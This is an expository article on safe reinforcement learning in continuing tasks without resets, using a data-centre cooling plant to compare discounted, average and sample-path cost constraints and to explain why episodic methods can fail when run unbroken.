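# Safe reinforcement learning in continuing tasks

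## Background: endless tasks, constraints and resets

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program learns to control a system by trying actions and observing the results. Safe reinforcement learning adds limits on what may happen to the system, such as a temperature that a machine should not exceed. In a continuing task, the program controls one system in a single unbroken run, without ever resetting it to a starting state. Resets are easy in simulators, and researchers have mostly studied learning algorithms that rely on them. A working factory can rarely be reset, so damage from one day carries over to the next.

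### The controller and the plant

A data centre's cooling plant is a convenient example. *A Survey of Constraint Formulations in Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Wachi, Shen and Sui, 2024) lists data centre cooling among the fields where reinforcement learning has made significant progress.

Once a minute the controller reads the plant's state, which includes temperatures, server load and the weather outside. It then picks an action, such as a set of pump and fan speeds. A minute later the plant is in a new state, partly because of the action and partly by chance, since server load can jump for reasons unrelated to cooling. The controller also receives a reward, a number that it tries to make large over time, such as the money saved on electricity. A policy is the rule that maps each state to an action, or to probabilities of actions, and learning means changing the policy based on experience.

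Together these pieces form a Markov decision process. "Markov" means that the probabilities of the next state depend only on the present state and action, so the state must capture everything else that affects those probabilities. If a worn pump cools less well and no sensor reading reflects the wear, temperature and load alone are not enough to define the state.

An agent that controls a plant with one action a minute takes 525,600 actions a year, and the task has no final action. The cost is 1 for each minute the plant is above its temperature limit and 0 otherwise. The safe set is the set of states in which the plant is required to stay, which here are the states at or below the limit. The total cost is therefore the number of minutes the plant spends outside the safe set.

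A reward alone would let the controller trade hot minutes for cheap electricity at whatever rate paid best. A constrained Markov decision process (CMDP) keeps the two apart. It has one reward to maximise and one or more costs to hold below a limit:

$$\max_{\pi} J_r(\pi) \quad \text{subject to} \quad J_c(\pi) \le d$$

Here $\pi$ is the policy, $J_r$ is the sum of its rewards, $J_c$ is the sum of its costs and $d$ is the limit. Eitan Altman's 1999 book *Constrained Markov Decision Processes* set out the theory for a single controller with several objectives, such as short delays and high throughput in a queue. Linear programming can solve many such problems when all the transition probabilities are known, but a reinforcement learner has to find them out by running the system.

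### Episodes and unbroken runs

In an episodic task, the interaction consists of separate attempts, such as games of chess or trips through a maze. After each attempt, an intervention called a reset returns the system to a starting state, and the next attempt begins independently of how the last one ended.

CMDPs are usually defined with episodes. Wachi and colleagues, in their survey, include a fixed episode length and a distribution of starting states in the definition, though they add that the key ideas extend to infinite runs. Neither is very meaningful for the cooling plant, which has no natural episode length and whose starting state was determined by the weather on the day it opened.

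*An Empirical Study of Deep Reinforcement Learning in Continuing Tasks* (Wan, Korenkevych and Zhu, 2025) defines continuing tasks slightly more broadly. It includes tasks with resets if rewards after the reset still matter, such as a cleaning robot that can ask someone to carry it back to its dock. The cooling plant fits the stricter definition, as do the paper's examples of inventory and portfolio management, where the designer cannot control the dynamics and a reset is impossible.

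### Two ways to add up costs that never stop

A plain sum of costs over an endless run is usually infinite, and an infinite sum can't separate a good policy from a bad one. One remedy is to discount. The discounted cost from starting state $s_0$ is

$$C_\gamma(\pi, s_0) = \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty} \gamma^t c_t \,\middle|\, s_0\right]$$

where $c_t$ is the cost at step $t$, $\mathbb{E}$ denotes an expected value and $\gamma$ is a number below 1. With $\gamma = 0.99$, a hot minute now counts as 1, a hot minute in an hour counts as 0.55, and a hot minute this time tomorrow counts as about 0.0000005. A plant that is always too hot has a discounted cost of $1/(1-\gamma) = 100$, so the sum stays finite.

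The other remedy is the long-run average cost:

$$\bar{C}(\pi, s_0) = \lim_{T\to\infty} \frac{1}{T}\, \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=0}^{T-1} c_t \,\middle|\, s_0\right]$$

*Reinforcement Learning* (2024), an overview of the field, replaces the sum of rewards with their average whenever the interaction may go on forever. An average gives every minute the same weight, so an average cost of 0.01 means that one minute in a hundred is hot, or 5,256 minutes a year.

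Limits on average cost and limits on discounted cost both have weaknesses. A plant that overheats for its whole first month and never again has a long-run average cost of zero. Calvo-Fullana, Chamon and Paternain (2021), in *Towards Safe Continuing Task Reinforcement Learning*, object to averages partly because averages don't capture such transient behaviour. Yu, Bae and Lee (2026), in *Learning Infinite-Horizon Average-Reward CMDPs via State Augmentation*, point out that a policy can respect a limit on discounted cost and still exceed the corresponding limit on average cost.

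A simplified version of the plant illustrates the difference. Suppose it has two states, normal and hot, and that under some fixed policy a normal minute leads to a hot one with probability 0.01, while a hot minute leads to a normal one with probability 0.19. In the long run the plant is hot for 0.01/(0.01 + 0.19) = 5% of the time. Its average cost is therefore 0.05, or 26,280 minutes a year, whichever state it started in. The discounted cost with $\gamma = 0.99$ depends on the starting state and is about 4.8 from a normal minute and about 9.6 from a hot one. Anyone who measures a discounted cost therefore has to specify the starting state, and a plant without resets may not be in that state when the measurement is due.

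### Where the system spends its time

An occupancy measure is a table of the share of time that a policy spends in each state, or in each pair of state and action. Yu, Baek and Lee (2026), in *Learning Weakly Communicating Average-Reward CMDPs*, write the long-run version as

$$q(s,a) = \lim_{T\to\infty} \frac{1}{T} \sum_{t=1}^{T} \Pr(s_t = s,\, a_t = a \mid s_1)$$

In the toy plant's long-run table, the shares are 95% normal and 5% hot. The discounted version weights step $t$ by $(1-\gamma)\gamma^t$, so the shares still add up to one. If the plant starts hot, the discounted share of hot is about 9.6%, because the first minutes get more weight.

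The average cost is the sum of each share multiplied by the cost of that state and action. Because this sum is linear in the shares, one can use linear programming to search over tables rather than policies. The shares in a table must be nonnegative and add up to one, and the share of time in each state must equal the flow into it from all states, including itself. One can then read the policy off the table as the proportion of the time in each state that goes to each action.

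The mixing time measures how long the starting state continues to matter. *Learning Infinite-Horizon Average-Reward Markov Decision Processes with Constraints* (2022) defines it as the time within which any policy, from any starting state, brings the distribution over states to within 1/4 of its long-run distribution. The distance between two distributions is the largest difference in the probability they give to any event. For the toy plant under its one policy, a hot start leaves a distance of $0.95 \times 0.8^t$ after $t$ minutes, which first drops below 1/4 at six minutes. A real plant with a large tank of chilled water could need many hours. The definition also takes the worst case over all policies, including unreasonable ones, and Calvo-Fullana and colleagues concede that mixing times are hard to estimate in practice except in very particular cases.

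### Can the system always get back?

Most theorems about endless runs assume something about which states the system can reach from which others. Three such assumptions are common, each weaker than the one before. All three refer to stationary policies, which apply the same rule at every step.

The strongest assumption is ergodicity, which means that under every stationary policy, the system keeps visiting every state and doesn't lock into a fixed cycle. For example, weather and server load might push a plant through every temperature band, whatever the controller does. Learning is easier in such a system because the agent reaches every state without deliberate exploration. Ergodicity also guarantees a finite mixing time, as *Constrained Reinforcement Learning with Average Reward Objective* (2024) notes.

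A unichain system may permanently leave some states, but under every policy it ends up moving within a single connected region. For example, a plant's brand-new filters lose their initial cleanness within weeks and never regain it, and the plant then moves among its ordinary states.

In a weakly communicating system, a bad policy can get stuck in some of the states, but another policy can always get out of them. For example, suppose a plant has two chillers and a changeover valve. A policy that never turns the valve leaves the plant on whichever chiller it started with, so the same policy has two possible long-run average rewards. *Distributionally Robust Average-Reward Reinforcement Learning* (2026) defines the condition formally by splitting the states into a set that can all reach one another under some stationary policy and a set that is transient under every stationary policy. Transient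 means that the system eventually leaves those states for good. Under this condition, the best achievable average reward is the same from every starting state.

In the weakly communicating case, adding a constraint can mean that there is no optimal stationary policy. Suppose a plant has two chillers, one cheap but often hot and the other expensive but cool, and each switch between them wastes some energy. The ideal is to split the time between them while switching as rarely as possible. A stationary policy looks only at the current state, so it has to switch at random, with some small probability each minute. Lowering that probability always gives a slightly better result as long as it stays above zero. At zero, the plant never switches, so it stays on one chiller.

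Even the weakest of the three assumptions rules out breakdowns that are both avoidable and permanent, which is a major limitation for safety. Wan and colleagues illustrate the difference with two simulated robots. They widened the leg movements of the four-legged Ant so that it could right itself after flipping over. The one-legged Hopper can't get up once it has fallen, and they argue that no algorithm can guarantee the quality of what it learns in systems like that. The cooling plant would also be unable to recover if its compressor burned out and there was no spare.

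Wachi and colleagues use "ergodicity" to mean that any state can be reached from any other under some suitable policy, which is much weaker than the definition above. They add that many practical applications don't meet even this weaker condition, because an agent can't recover by itself from a catastrophic action.

### A price on hot minutes

Many algorithms handle the constraint by turning it into a price. The Lagrange multiplier $\lambda$ is that price, and it converts the constrained problem into an ordinary one, with the objective

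$$L(\pi, \lambda) = J_r(\pi) - \lambda\,\bigl(J_c(\pi) - d\bigr)$$

A primal-dual method alternates between two moves. It improves the policy at the current price, and then it adjusts the price according to how the policy did:

$$\lambda \leftarrow \max\bigl(0,\; \lambda + \eta\,(J_c(\pi) - d)\bigr)$$

where $\eta$ is a step size. Take the toy plant, with its average cost of 0.05, and set the limit at 0.01. Let the price start at 2 and the step size be 10. The new price is 2 + 10 × (0.05 − 0.01) = 2.4. The controller now trains on its ordinary reward minus 2.4 for each hot minute, which makes earlier cooling worth more of the electricity bill. If the improved policy has an average cost of 0.008, there is slack, and the price drifts down to 2.4 + 10 × (0.008 − 0.01) = 2.38.

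Lagrangian methods are attractive because nobody has to guess the right penalty weight in advance. Their theoretical basis is strong duality, which means that with the best weight, the penalized problem has the same optimal value as the constrained one. For long-run averages, Altman's book covers the unichain case, and Yu, Baek and Lee extended the result to weakly communicating systems with finitely many states and actions.

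### A safe policy and safe learning

In that example, the Lagrange multiplier rose only after the plant had overheated. A primal-dual method can therefore reach an excellent policy after the plant has spent many minutes too hot. Ending with a safe policy and staying safe while learning it are different aims, and readers can easily mistake a guarantee of one for a guarantee of the other.

Suppose that the controller takes 30 days to learn and the plant is too hot for a fifth of that time. That makes 8,640 hot minutes, while a limit of 0.01 allows only 5,256 in a whole year. The final policy may be flawless, and the first month won't affect its long-run average cost, but the heat may have damaged the servers.

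In their survey, Wachi and colleagues note whether each algorithm's safety guarantee covers training or only the result after convergence. They list 18 algorithms that learn by interacting with the system under a limit on expected cumulative cost, one of the most popular kinds of constraint. Twelve have no theoretical safety guarantee, five have one that holds only after convergence, and one, DOPE, has a guarantee that also covers training. Algorithms that learn from recorded data are safe during training because they don't interact with the system, but someone must have run the system to collect that data.

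In 2021, Calvo-Fullana and colleagues made the same distinction between learning safety and learning safely, specifically for continuing tasks. Their strict standard of safety requires that, with at least a stated probability, the system never leaves the safe set during the run. According to them, learning safely requires the learner to manage without restarts and the runs it learns from to be safe. Their theory, built on a primal-dual algorithm, addresses learning without restarts. For safety during the runs, they presented an encouraging simulation and left the guarantees to future work.

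## What goes wrong when an episodic method runs without resets

Learning algorithms depend on resets more than their descriptions suggest. Sharma, Xu and colleagues (2021), in *Autonomous Reinforcement Learning*, put the usual interval between resets at 100 to 1,000 steps. On the cooling plant, 1,000 one-minute steps take just under 17 hours. If an engineer removes the reset from a safe learning method built for 1,000-minute episodes and changes nothing else, the program still runs and its output may look normal. But the method's safety depended on the reset in several ways.

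### A budget per episode

If the method keeps the plant to 5 hot minutes per 1,000-minute episode, the same rate allows 2,628 hot minutes a year. Resets prevent more than 5 of those minutes from coming in a row. If the plant runs without resets and the operator checks only the yearly rate, all 2,628 can come in a row, for almost 44 hours of continuous heat.

A CMDP normally limits the expected cost, which is looser still. An expected 5 hot minutes per episode could mean that one episode in 200 is hot throughout and the other 199 are fine. The reset ends the bad episode after 1,000 minutes. Without it, the heat lasts until the controller gets the temperature down, and a controller that failed to do so for 1,000 minutes may well fail for the next 1,000. The expected 5 minutes depended on the reset as well as the policy, so even an average rate of 5 hot minutes per 1,000 may not hold without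 resets.

### Measuring from the wrong state

Many algorithms improve a policy by estimating a gradient, which is the direction in which small changes to the policy's parameters $\theta$ raise the objective fastest. For a discounted objective $V$ measured from starting state $s_0$, the gradient is, up to a constant factor,

$$\nabla_\theta V_{s_0}(\theta) \propto \mathbb{E}_{(s,a)\sim\mu_{s_0}}\bigl[\,Q(s,a)\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a \mid s)\,\bigr]$$

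Here $Q(s,a)$ is the expected discounted sum of rewards, with costs included, after taking action $a$ in state $s$, and $\mu_{s_0}$ is the discounted occupancy measure from $s_0$. The update favours actions with high $Q$ and gives most weight to the states that the plant visits soon and often after $s_0$.

To collect samples with those weights, the learner puts the plant in $s_0$, runs it for a random time (with a 1% chance of stopping each minute if $\gamma = 0.99$), records the state and action, and starts again from $s_0$. Estimating the constraint also requires starting from $s_0$. After $k$ updates, however, a plant without resets is in some other state $s_k$, and Calvo-Fullana and colleagues point out that the unbiased estimates available are then for $s_k$.

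In the toy plant, the discounted cost is about 4.8 from a normal minute and 9.6 from a hot one. If the limit is 6, a learner that measures from a normal minute finds the cost below the limit and lowers the Lagrange multiplier, but if it measures the same policy from a hot minute, it finds a violation and raises the multiplier.

The toy plant's starting state stops affecting it within minutes, so these errors largely average out. Over a long run, the mean estimate is 5.0, compared with a true value of 4.8 from a normal start. The errors are much worse in the plant with two chillers and a valve that the policy never turns. If that plant started on the cool chiller and an earlier experiment left it on the hot one, further data collected under the policy can't be used to estimate the policy's cost from the original start. Calvo-Fullana and colleagues bound the error for systems where the effect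 of the starting state fades quickly enough.

If the learner optimises from the plant's current state rather than its original one, the problem changes with every update. Nguyen and Cheng (2023), in *Provable Reset-free Reinforcement Learning by No-Regret Reduction*, note that CMDPs with different starting states generally don't share an optimal Markov policy. They add that most provable methods for safe reinforcement learning assume the same distribution of starting states in every episode. Those proofs don't apply to a plant that starts each experiment in the state where the last one ended.

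### One run instead of an average

Some guarantees hold only on average over episodes. Suppose training produces one policy that never overheats the plant and another that overheats it for 10 minutes per episode. Choosing between them by coin flip before each episode gives an average of 5 minutes per episode, which meets the budget, and over 500 episodes the actual average will be close to 5. Some primal-dual algorithms have this kind of guarantee, which applies to a policy drawn at random from all those tried during training rather than to the last one.

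In a continuing task, an operator who flips the coin once and installs the chosen policy has a 50% chance of 5,256 hot minutes a year, twice the allowance. Flipping again every 1,000 minutes doesn't quite reproduce the episodic result, because the thrifty policy may leave the chilled-water tank nearly empty, and the careful policy avoided hot minutes in episodes that began with a full tank.

An expected long-run average has a similar weakness. Suppose luck in the first week determines whether a policy settles into a pattern that never overheats the plant (99% probability) or one that always does (1%). Its expected average cost is 0.01. An operator with a hundred plants should expect one to be permanently hot, while an operator with a single plant will have either no problem or a disaster. Ergodicity rules this out, because every run of an ergodic system under a fixed policy has the same long-run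 average. Without that assumption, the expected average includes runs that the operator will never see. In the formal definition by Sharma and colleagues, the system draws its starting state exactly once.

### Damage that stays

Suppose a policy works the compressor so hard that the compressor has a 1-in-200,000 chance of burning out each minute, after which the plant stays hot. In a 1,000-minute episode, the chance of a burnout is about 0.5%. A burnout comes halfway through on average, so it causes about 500 hot minutes. The expected cost is therefore 2.5 hot minutes per episode, half the budget, and the policy satisfies the constraint. Without resets or a spare compressor, the chance of a burnout within a year is about 93%, and the long-run average cost is 1, the worst possible value.

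Learning adds to the danger because an episodic learner may cause several burnouts while finding out about them. Robots have similar problems. Sharma and colleagues mention an arm that pushes an object out of its own reach, and Nguyen and Cheng mention one that knocks a block off the table.

Methods that reduce the number of resets help only in part. Nguyen and Cheng prove that, with their algorithm, the number of resets grows no faster than roughly the square root of the number of episodes, provided that some policy can avoid resets from every episode's start. That is a good result for a robot with a human minder, but not for a plant that can never be reset. *Leave no Trace* (2017) has the learner abort an attempt early to avoid irreversible states. On a pushing task, a more cautious threshold cut manual resets by 33% with nearly the same reward. Prajapat, Köhler and colleagues (2025), in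 *Safe and Near-Optimal Control with Online Dynamics Learning*, observe that even methods designed to keep learning safe often need resets.

### Cutting the run into artificial episodes

One partial adaptation is to keep the episodes and drop only the physical reset. The software ends the episode every 1,000 minutes and starts a new one in whatever state the plant is in. Farrahi and Mahmood (2025), in *Learning Without Time-Based Embodiment Resets in Soft-Actor Critic*, stress that the end of an episode and a physical reset can each occur without the other. Without resets, the episodes are no longer independent.

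Dividing the run into artificial episodes doesn't restore the cap on harm. If the plant runs hot for the last five minutes of one episode and the first five of the next, it runs hot for ten minutes in a row, yet both episodes stay within their budgets. A worse problem is that a score that stops at the end of an episode doesn't account for the plant's condition at the start of the next one.

*Time Limits in Reinforcement Learning* (Pardo, Tavakoli and colleagues, 2017) illustrates this with a two-state game. In the first state, the agent can stay for a reward of 0 or jump to the second for a reward of 1. The second state gives a reward of −1 per step and has no exit. If the game lasts $T$ steps and the agent knows how much time is left, its best plan is to wait for $T-1$ steps and jump on the last one. A cooling controller that knows the time left could do much the same by switching off the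 chillers just before each episode ends, which would save electricity in that episode but leave the heat for the next.

The one-legged Hopper learned a similar trick in the same paper. Trained to cover as much distance as possible in a fixed time, it threw itself forward just before the end and fell. Cutting a run into blocks can be a sound approximation, but there is no guarantee of that unless someone works out what each cut loses.

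### Treating a time limit as an ending

Hiding the clock from the learner prevents such timing, but it makes another error more damaging. Many deep reinforcement learning algorithms estimate a value $v(s)$ for each state, which is the discounted sum of what follows. They do this by bootstrapping, meaning that they use their own estimate for the next state to improve the estimate for the present one. For costs, after a step from $s$ to $s'$ with cost $c$, the target for $v(s)$ is

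$$y = \begin{cases} c & \text{if the task truly ends} \\ c + \gamma\, v(s') & \text{otherwise, including at a time limit} \end{cases}$$

According to Pardo and colleagues, a common mistake is to use the first line at time limits too. On the plant, this means assuming that no costs occur after minute 1,000. Suppose the toy plant is hot at that minute and still hot a minute later. The correct target is 1 + 0.99 × 9.6, or about 10.5, but the mistaken one is 1. The same step at minute 500 gives a target of about 10.5. If the learner's input doesn't include the time, its estimate ends up as a blend of 1 and 10.5.

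If time limits fall equally often in every state and episodes last $T$ steps, one update in $T$ leaves out the future, which has the same effect as multiplying $\gamma$ by $1 - 1/T$. A plant that is always hot has a true discounted cost of 100 at $\gamma = 0.99$, but the learner would estimate about 91 with 1,000-minute episodes and about 34 with 50-minute episodes. At $\gamma = 0.999$, it would estimate 500 instead of 1,000 with 1,000-minute episodes. The error makes the controller shortsighted when it affects rewards, and makes a policy look safer than it is when it affects costs.

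The fix is to use the second line whenever an episode ended only because it reached the time limit. Pardo and colleagues used this fix to train Hopper in episodes of only 200 steps, and the robot learned to hop for at least a million steps. *Learning to Locomote* (2020) reports significant improvements from the same change, particularly on two simulated robots that often reach the time limit. *Stochastic Decision Horizons for Survival-Based Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes this change as standard practice. Even so, according to *Do We Really Need Immediate Resets?* (2026), researchers have studied how to handle episode boundaries far less than policy design or reward shaping.

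This corrects only the accounting. During training, Hopper still went back to a starting position after every episode, which is legitimate in a simulator. *Stochastic Resetting Accelerates Reinforcement Learning Beyond Random Search* (2026) explains that random returns to the start change the training data but not the best policy, at least for a learner that keeps a table of values and doesn't update it on the jump itself. The operator of a real plant can't collect data with such resets.

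### Deep reinforcement learning with the resets removed

Several groups have measured how well ordinary deep reinforcement learning works when resets are rare or absent. Their experiments measure reward and impose no safety limit, so they show how much worse the agent learns, but not how many minutes a plant would spend too hot.

Sharma and colleagues trained soft actor-critic (SAC) on a simulated cheetah and a simulated fish, with resets every 1,000 to 200,000 steps. Performance fell sharply as resets became rarer, even for the cheetah, which runs on an endless plane and so in theory shouldn't be affected by the reset interval. The researchers attribute the drop to long chains of bootstrapping, in which each estimate depends on the next. Deliberately making the time-limit error every 1,000 steps broke these chains and largely fixed the cheetah's problem. It didn't help the fish, which has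 to reach a target and must move away from it again before it can practise.

They also built a benchmark, EARL, with resets only every 100,000 to 400,000 steps. On a task where a robot arm puts a peg into a hole, training with frequent resets scored a perfect 1.00, while the best of three methods designed for rare resets scored 0.02. But on a tabletop task, policies trained with frequent resets lost 37.4% of their performance when they started from random positions, against 2% and 14.3% for two of the methods designed for rare resets. This weakness matters for a plant because a long unbroken run is likely to take it far from its usual starting states. *Continual Reinforcement Learning Is an Integration Problem* (2026) points out that EARL still has some resets, so it doesn't show how learning would go with none.

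Wan and colleagues removed resets completely. They used five tasks in the MuJoCo physics simulator: swimming, standing up from the floor (HumanoidStandup), reaching a target, pushing an object, and walking with the modified Ant. They ran four well-known algorithms ten times on each task, for 3 million steps per run. They repeated the experiment with random resets, at probabilities of 0.01, 0.001 and 0.0001 per step, and compared the best of the three variants with the version without resets. The table gives the percentage improvement in final reward with resets, with a random policy's reward as the zero point.

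| Task | DDPG | TD3 | SAC | PPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Swimmer | 370 | 465 | 1,384 | 9 |
| HumanoidStandup | 35 | 47 | 201 | 13 |
| Reacher | not meaningful | 0.6 | 5 | 3 |
| Pusher | 2 | −1 | −0.4 | 0.4 |
| Modified Ant | 37 | 46 | 150 | 34 |

SAC's 1,384% means that without resets it achieved only about 7% of the gain over random behaviour that it achieved with them. On Swimmer, HumanoidStandup and Ant, no algorithm learned a reasonable policy in most of its reset-free runs. On Pusher, the algorithms performed well with or without resets. DDPG has no percentage for Reacher because its policy without resets was worse than random. In half of the runs, DDPG found a decent policy and then lost it.

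Wan and colleagues traced the losses to two causes. On HumanoidStandup, the robot stayed in a poor position near the floor for long periods. It could have escaped, and a random reset would have moved it. On Swimmer, the angle of the robot's front segment drifted from 0 to about −50 radians within the first million steps. The learner kept receiving angle values it had never seen, though a full turn leaves the robot physically unchanged. Converting every angle to its equivalent within one turn is an easy fix, and it improved DDPG, TD3 and SAC by 1,608%, 347% and 1,027% respectively. A cooling plant's controller could have the same problem with an electricity meter that counts up forever.

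Lengthening the horizon by raising $\gamma$ from 0.99 to 0.999 also hurt the algorithms on most tasks. Adding 100 to every reward usually hurt them severely, even though it doesn't change which policy is best in a continuing task. With either change, a large constant in the value estimates masks the small differences between states. Subtracting a running estimate of the average reward helped, with average gains ranging from 9% for PPO to 158% for SAC, though nearly all of SAC's gain came from Swimmer.

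Another set of tasks kept the resets but treated them as ordinary events with a penalty. A robot that fell or was about to fall was put back on its feet, and 10 was subtracted from its reward. TD3 trained this way on the Humanoid robot earned more per step than TD3 trained to stop counting rewards at the reset (7.92 against 5.67), but it needed 112 resets in 10,000 steps instead of 0.4. In a follow-up, raising the penalty from 1 to 100 cut the resets from 275 to about 6, and the reward before the penalty went up. If the plant's designers treat an emergency repair as a routine event with a small penalty, they should expect the controller to trigger repairs often.

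Farrahi and Mahmood looked for ways to make up for the missing resets. They trained a version of SAC on a simulated two-joint arm, with and without a reset every 50 steps. Without resets, most of the ten runs failed or learned much more slowly, and the arm often stood still or got stuck at a joint limit. Normalising the signals inside the value network fixed this in simulation, but on a real robot arm it repeatedly triggered emergency stops. They also tried making the policy more random whenever its performance stalled or got worse, which worked in simulation and in a single run on the real arm. On the cooling plant, this would mean trying more random pump and fan speeds when the plant was already performing badly, which a safety limit may not allow.

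## Choosing a safety requirement for a run that never ends

"Keep the plant cool" can mean at least six different things over an endless run, and a policy that satisfies one can fail another badly. Which one the owner asks for determines, for example, whether the controller may try random fan speeds when the plant is already too hot. In the formulas below, $c_t$ is 1 if minute $t$ is hot and 0 otherwise, and the limit $d$ is 0.01.

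### Discounted cost

Many algorithms use a limit on discounted cost. Wachi and colleagues explain its popularity by its form: the cost is a discounted sum just like the reward, so a Lagrange multiplier can merge the two into one objective. Multiplying the sum by $1-\gamma$ turns it into a weighted average between 0 and 1, which is easier to compare with a share of hot minutes:

$$(1-\gamma)\,\mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\gamma^t c_t\right] \le d$$

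Suppose $\gamma$ is 0.99 and a policy saves electricity by running the compressor so hard that it burns out after 500 minutes. The plant is never hot before that and always hot afterwards. The policy's normalised discounted cost is $0.99^{500}$, or about 0.0066, so it meets the limit of 0.01 even though its long-run average cost is 1. A policy that leaves the plant hot for only the first two minutes has a normalised discounted cost of 0.0199, which exceeds the limit.

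A larger $\gamma$ makes the problem rarer but doesn't remove it. A policy that ruins the plant after $n$ minutes passes if $\gamma^n \le 0.01$. The smallest such $n$ is 459 minutes at $\gamma = 0.99$, about three days at 0.999 and about 320 days at 0.99999.

Agnihotri, Jain and Luo (2024) make the general point in the introduction to *ACPO* that discounted cost limits push an optimiser towards policies that are safe in the short term but not in the long term. They offer this as a reason for their algorithm, which works with long-run averages, and not as a theorem. Their theory also assumes ergodicity, which rules out permanent burnouts. In an ergodic system, the discounted and average costs can still differ, but usually by less. The toy plant from earlier has a long-run average cost of 0.05 and a normalised discounted cost of about 0.048 when it starts from a normal minute, so it would meet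 a limit of 0.049 on the discounted cost but exceed the same limit on the average.

For any single policy in an ergodic system, the normalised discounted cost approaches the long-run average as $\gamma$ approaches 1. Zhang and Ross (2021), in *On-Policy Deep Reinforcement Learning for the Average-Reward Criterion*, cite David Blackwell's stronger result that, in problems with only a reward, a policy that is optimal for the discounted sum is also optimal for the average if $\gamma$ is close enough to 1. They add that deep reinforcement learning algorithms typically break down when $\gamma$ is too close to 1, so simply raising $\gamma$ is often not an option in practice.

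The usual constraint allows the burnout because it limits only the cost measured from the starting state. If the same limit applied from every state the plant reached, the policy would violate it at minute 500, when its discounted cost from then on is 1. A policy that met the limit from every state would also have an expected long-run average cost of at most $d$, because averaging the discounted costs over all starting minutes gives each hot minute the same total weight in the long run.

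Discounting makes sense when later costs matter less. The discounted cost equals the expected total cost of a plant that has a probability of $1-\gamma$ of closing permanently each minute. With $\gamma = 0.99$, the plant would last 100 minutes on average, which is unrealistic for a data centre. If the costs are monetary, an interest rate of 5% a year corresponds to a $\gamma$ of about 0.9999999 per minute, far closer to 1 than the values most learning algorithms use.

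### An average over runs and an average on each run

A limit on expected long-run average cost, $\bar{C}(\pi, s_0) \le d$, accounts for the burnout because it gives every minute the same weight. But the expectation is still an average over possible runs, and the operator's single run can exceed the limit even when the expectation meets it.

Suppose the weather in the plant's first week determines which of two loops the plant settles into permanently, with equal chances. In one loop the plant is never hot, and in the other it is hot 2% of the time. The expected long-run average is 0.5 × 0 + 0.5 × 0.02 = 0.01, which meets the limit, although no single run has that average. Half of all runs have 10,512 hot minutes a year, twice the allowance.

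The stricter alternative is a sample-path constraint, which applies to the average on almost every single run:

$$\Pr\left(\limsup_{T\to\infty} \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=0}^{T-1} c_t \le d\right) = 1$$

The "limsup" is the highest level that the running average keeps returning to, so the formula also covers averages that never converge. "Almost every" means the exceptions have total probability zero. The two-loop policy fails this test because it exceeds the limit with probability one half.

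*Markov Decision Processes with Sample Path Constraints* (Ross and Varadarajan, 1989) compares the two requirements. They are equivalent for certain classes of systems, but for many nontrivial problems they have different feasible policies and different optimal policies. How much the choice matters depends on whether the plant can get from one loop to the other.

In a unichain system, all runs of a stationary policy share the same long-run average, so any stationary policy that meets one requirement also meets the other.

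In a weakly communicating system, a policy can meet the limit in expectation but fail on half its runs, while another policy can meet it on almost every run. *On the Empirical State-Action Frequencies in Markov Decision Processes Under General Policies* (Mannor and Tsitsiklis, 2005) proves that if some policy achieves certain long-run shares of time on average over runs, then some policy achieves the same shares on almost every run. Its example has two states, and the controller chooses the next state at each step. If the controller starts in a random state and stays there, each state has an expected share of one half, but every run spends all its time in one state. The controller can get equal shares on each run by spending one step in the first state, two in the second, three in the first, and so on.

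If a valve let the plant move between its two loops, the operator could do the same with days instead of steps. Every run would then have an average of 0.01, because the switches would become too rare to affect it. Mannor and Tsitsiklis also show that, under a suitable policy, the probability of missing the target shares by a given amount falls exponentially with time. So in such systems the stricter requirement does not reduce the achievable long-run reward, but the operator has to choose the policy more carefully.

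If no valve connects the loops, the requirements differ. When half the runs end up in the hot loop whatever the controller does, no policy can satisfy the sample-path constraint. A policy can still satisfy the expected limit, but only because that limit allows a 50% chance of permanent failure.

The sample-path constraint also has some mathematical advantages. In 1991 Ross and Varadarajan showed in *Multichain Markov Decision Processes with a Sample Path Constraint* that if at least one policy satisfies the constraint, some stationary policy comes as close as desired to the best reward. They had found earlier that this isn't always true for the expected limit.

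*On constrained Markov decision processes* (1996) adds that, under an expected limit, the only optimal policy can violate Bellman's principle of optimality. Under this principle, the rest of an optimal plan is still optimal from whatever state the system has reached. Sample-path constraints avoid this problem. Suppose leaving the hot loop is possible but expensive. An operator who landed there and recalculated would find an average of 0.02 and pay to leave. The original plan may keep the plant there, because runs in the cool loop offset the hot loop's higher average.

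With a reward and no constraint, there is no limit that the average over runs can meet while some runs break it, and the two criteria agree much more often. *Learning in Markov Decision Processes under Constraints* (2020) credits Ross and Varadarajan with showing this for communicating systems, where some policy leads from any state to any other. *Sample-path optimality and variance-minimization of average cost Markov control processes* (1999) proves a similar equivalence for stationary policies in more general state spaces, under suitable conditions. These results do not carry over to safety limits.

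### Can a cool week make up for a hot one?

A long-run average describes an infinite run, but an operator needs a running total. Cumulative violation is the cost in excess of the limit, summed over the run so far. Suppose the operator counts by the week. A week has 10,080 minutes, so a limit of 0.01 allows $b = 100.8$ hot minutes. If $C_k$ is the number of hot minutes in week $k$, the signed and positive-part violations after $K$ weeks are

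$$V_{\text{signed}}(K) = \left[\sum_{k=1}^{K}(C_k - b)\right]_+ \qquad V_{\text{pos}}(K) = \sum_{k=1}^{K}\left[C_k - b\right]_+$$

where $[x]_+$ is $x$ if $x$ is positive and 0 otherwise. In the signed version, a cool week can offset a hot one. In the positive-part version it can't.

If the plant is hot 2% of the time in odd weeks and never in even weeks, it exceeds the allowance by 100.8 minutes in each odd week and stays under it by the same amount in each even week. The signed violation is zero after 52 weeks and again after 520 weeks, while the positive-part violation grows from about 2,621 minutes to about 26,208 minutes.

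Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Primal-Dual Representation Learning for Low-Rank Constrained MDPs*, call the two kinds soft and hard violation and note the same asymmetry. Hard violation can grow linearly even when soft violation is zero, but if hard violation grows more slowly than linearly, so does soft violation. They warn that keeping either total small doesn't make every episode safe during learning.

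Primal-dual methods are prone to this cancellation because the Lagrange multiplier rises after a hot week and falls after a cool one. The learner can alternate between hot and cool weeks for a long time while its signed violation stays near zero. Readers of a theorem about cumulative violation should therefore check whether the positive part is inside or outside the sum.

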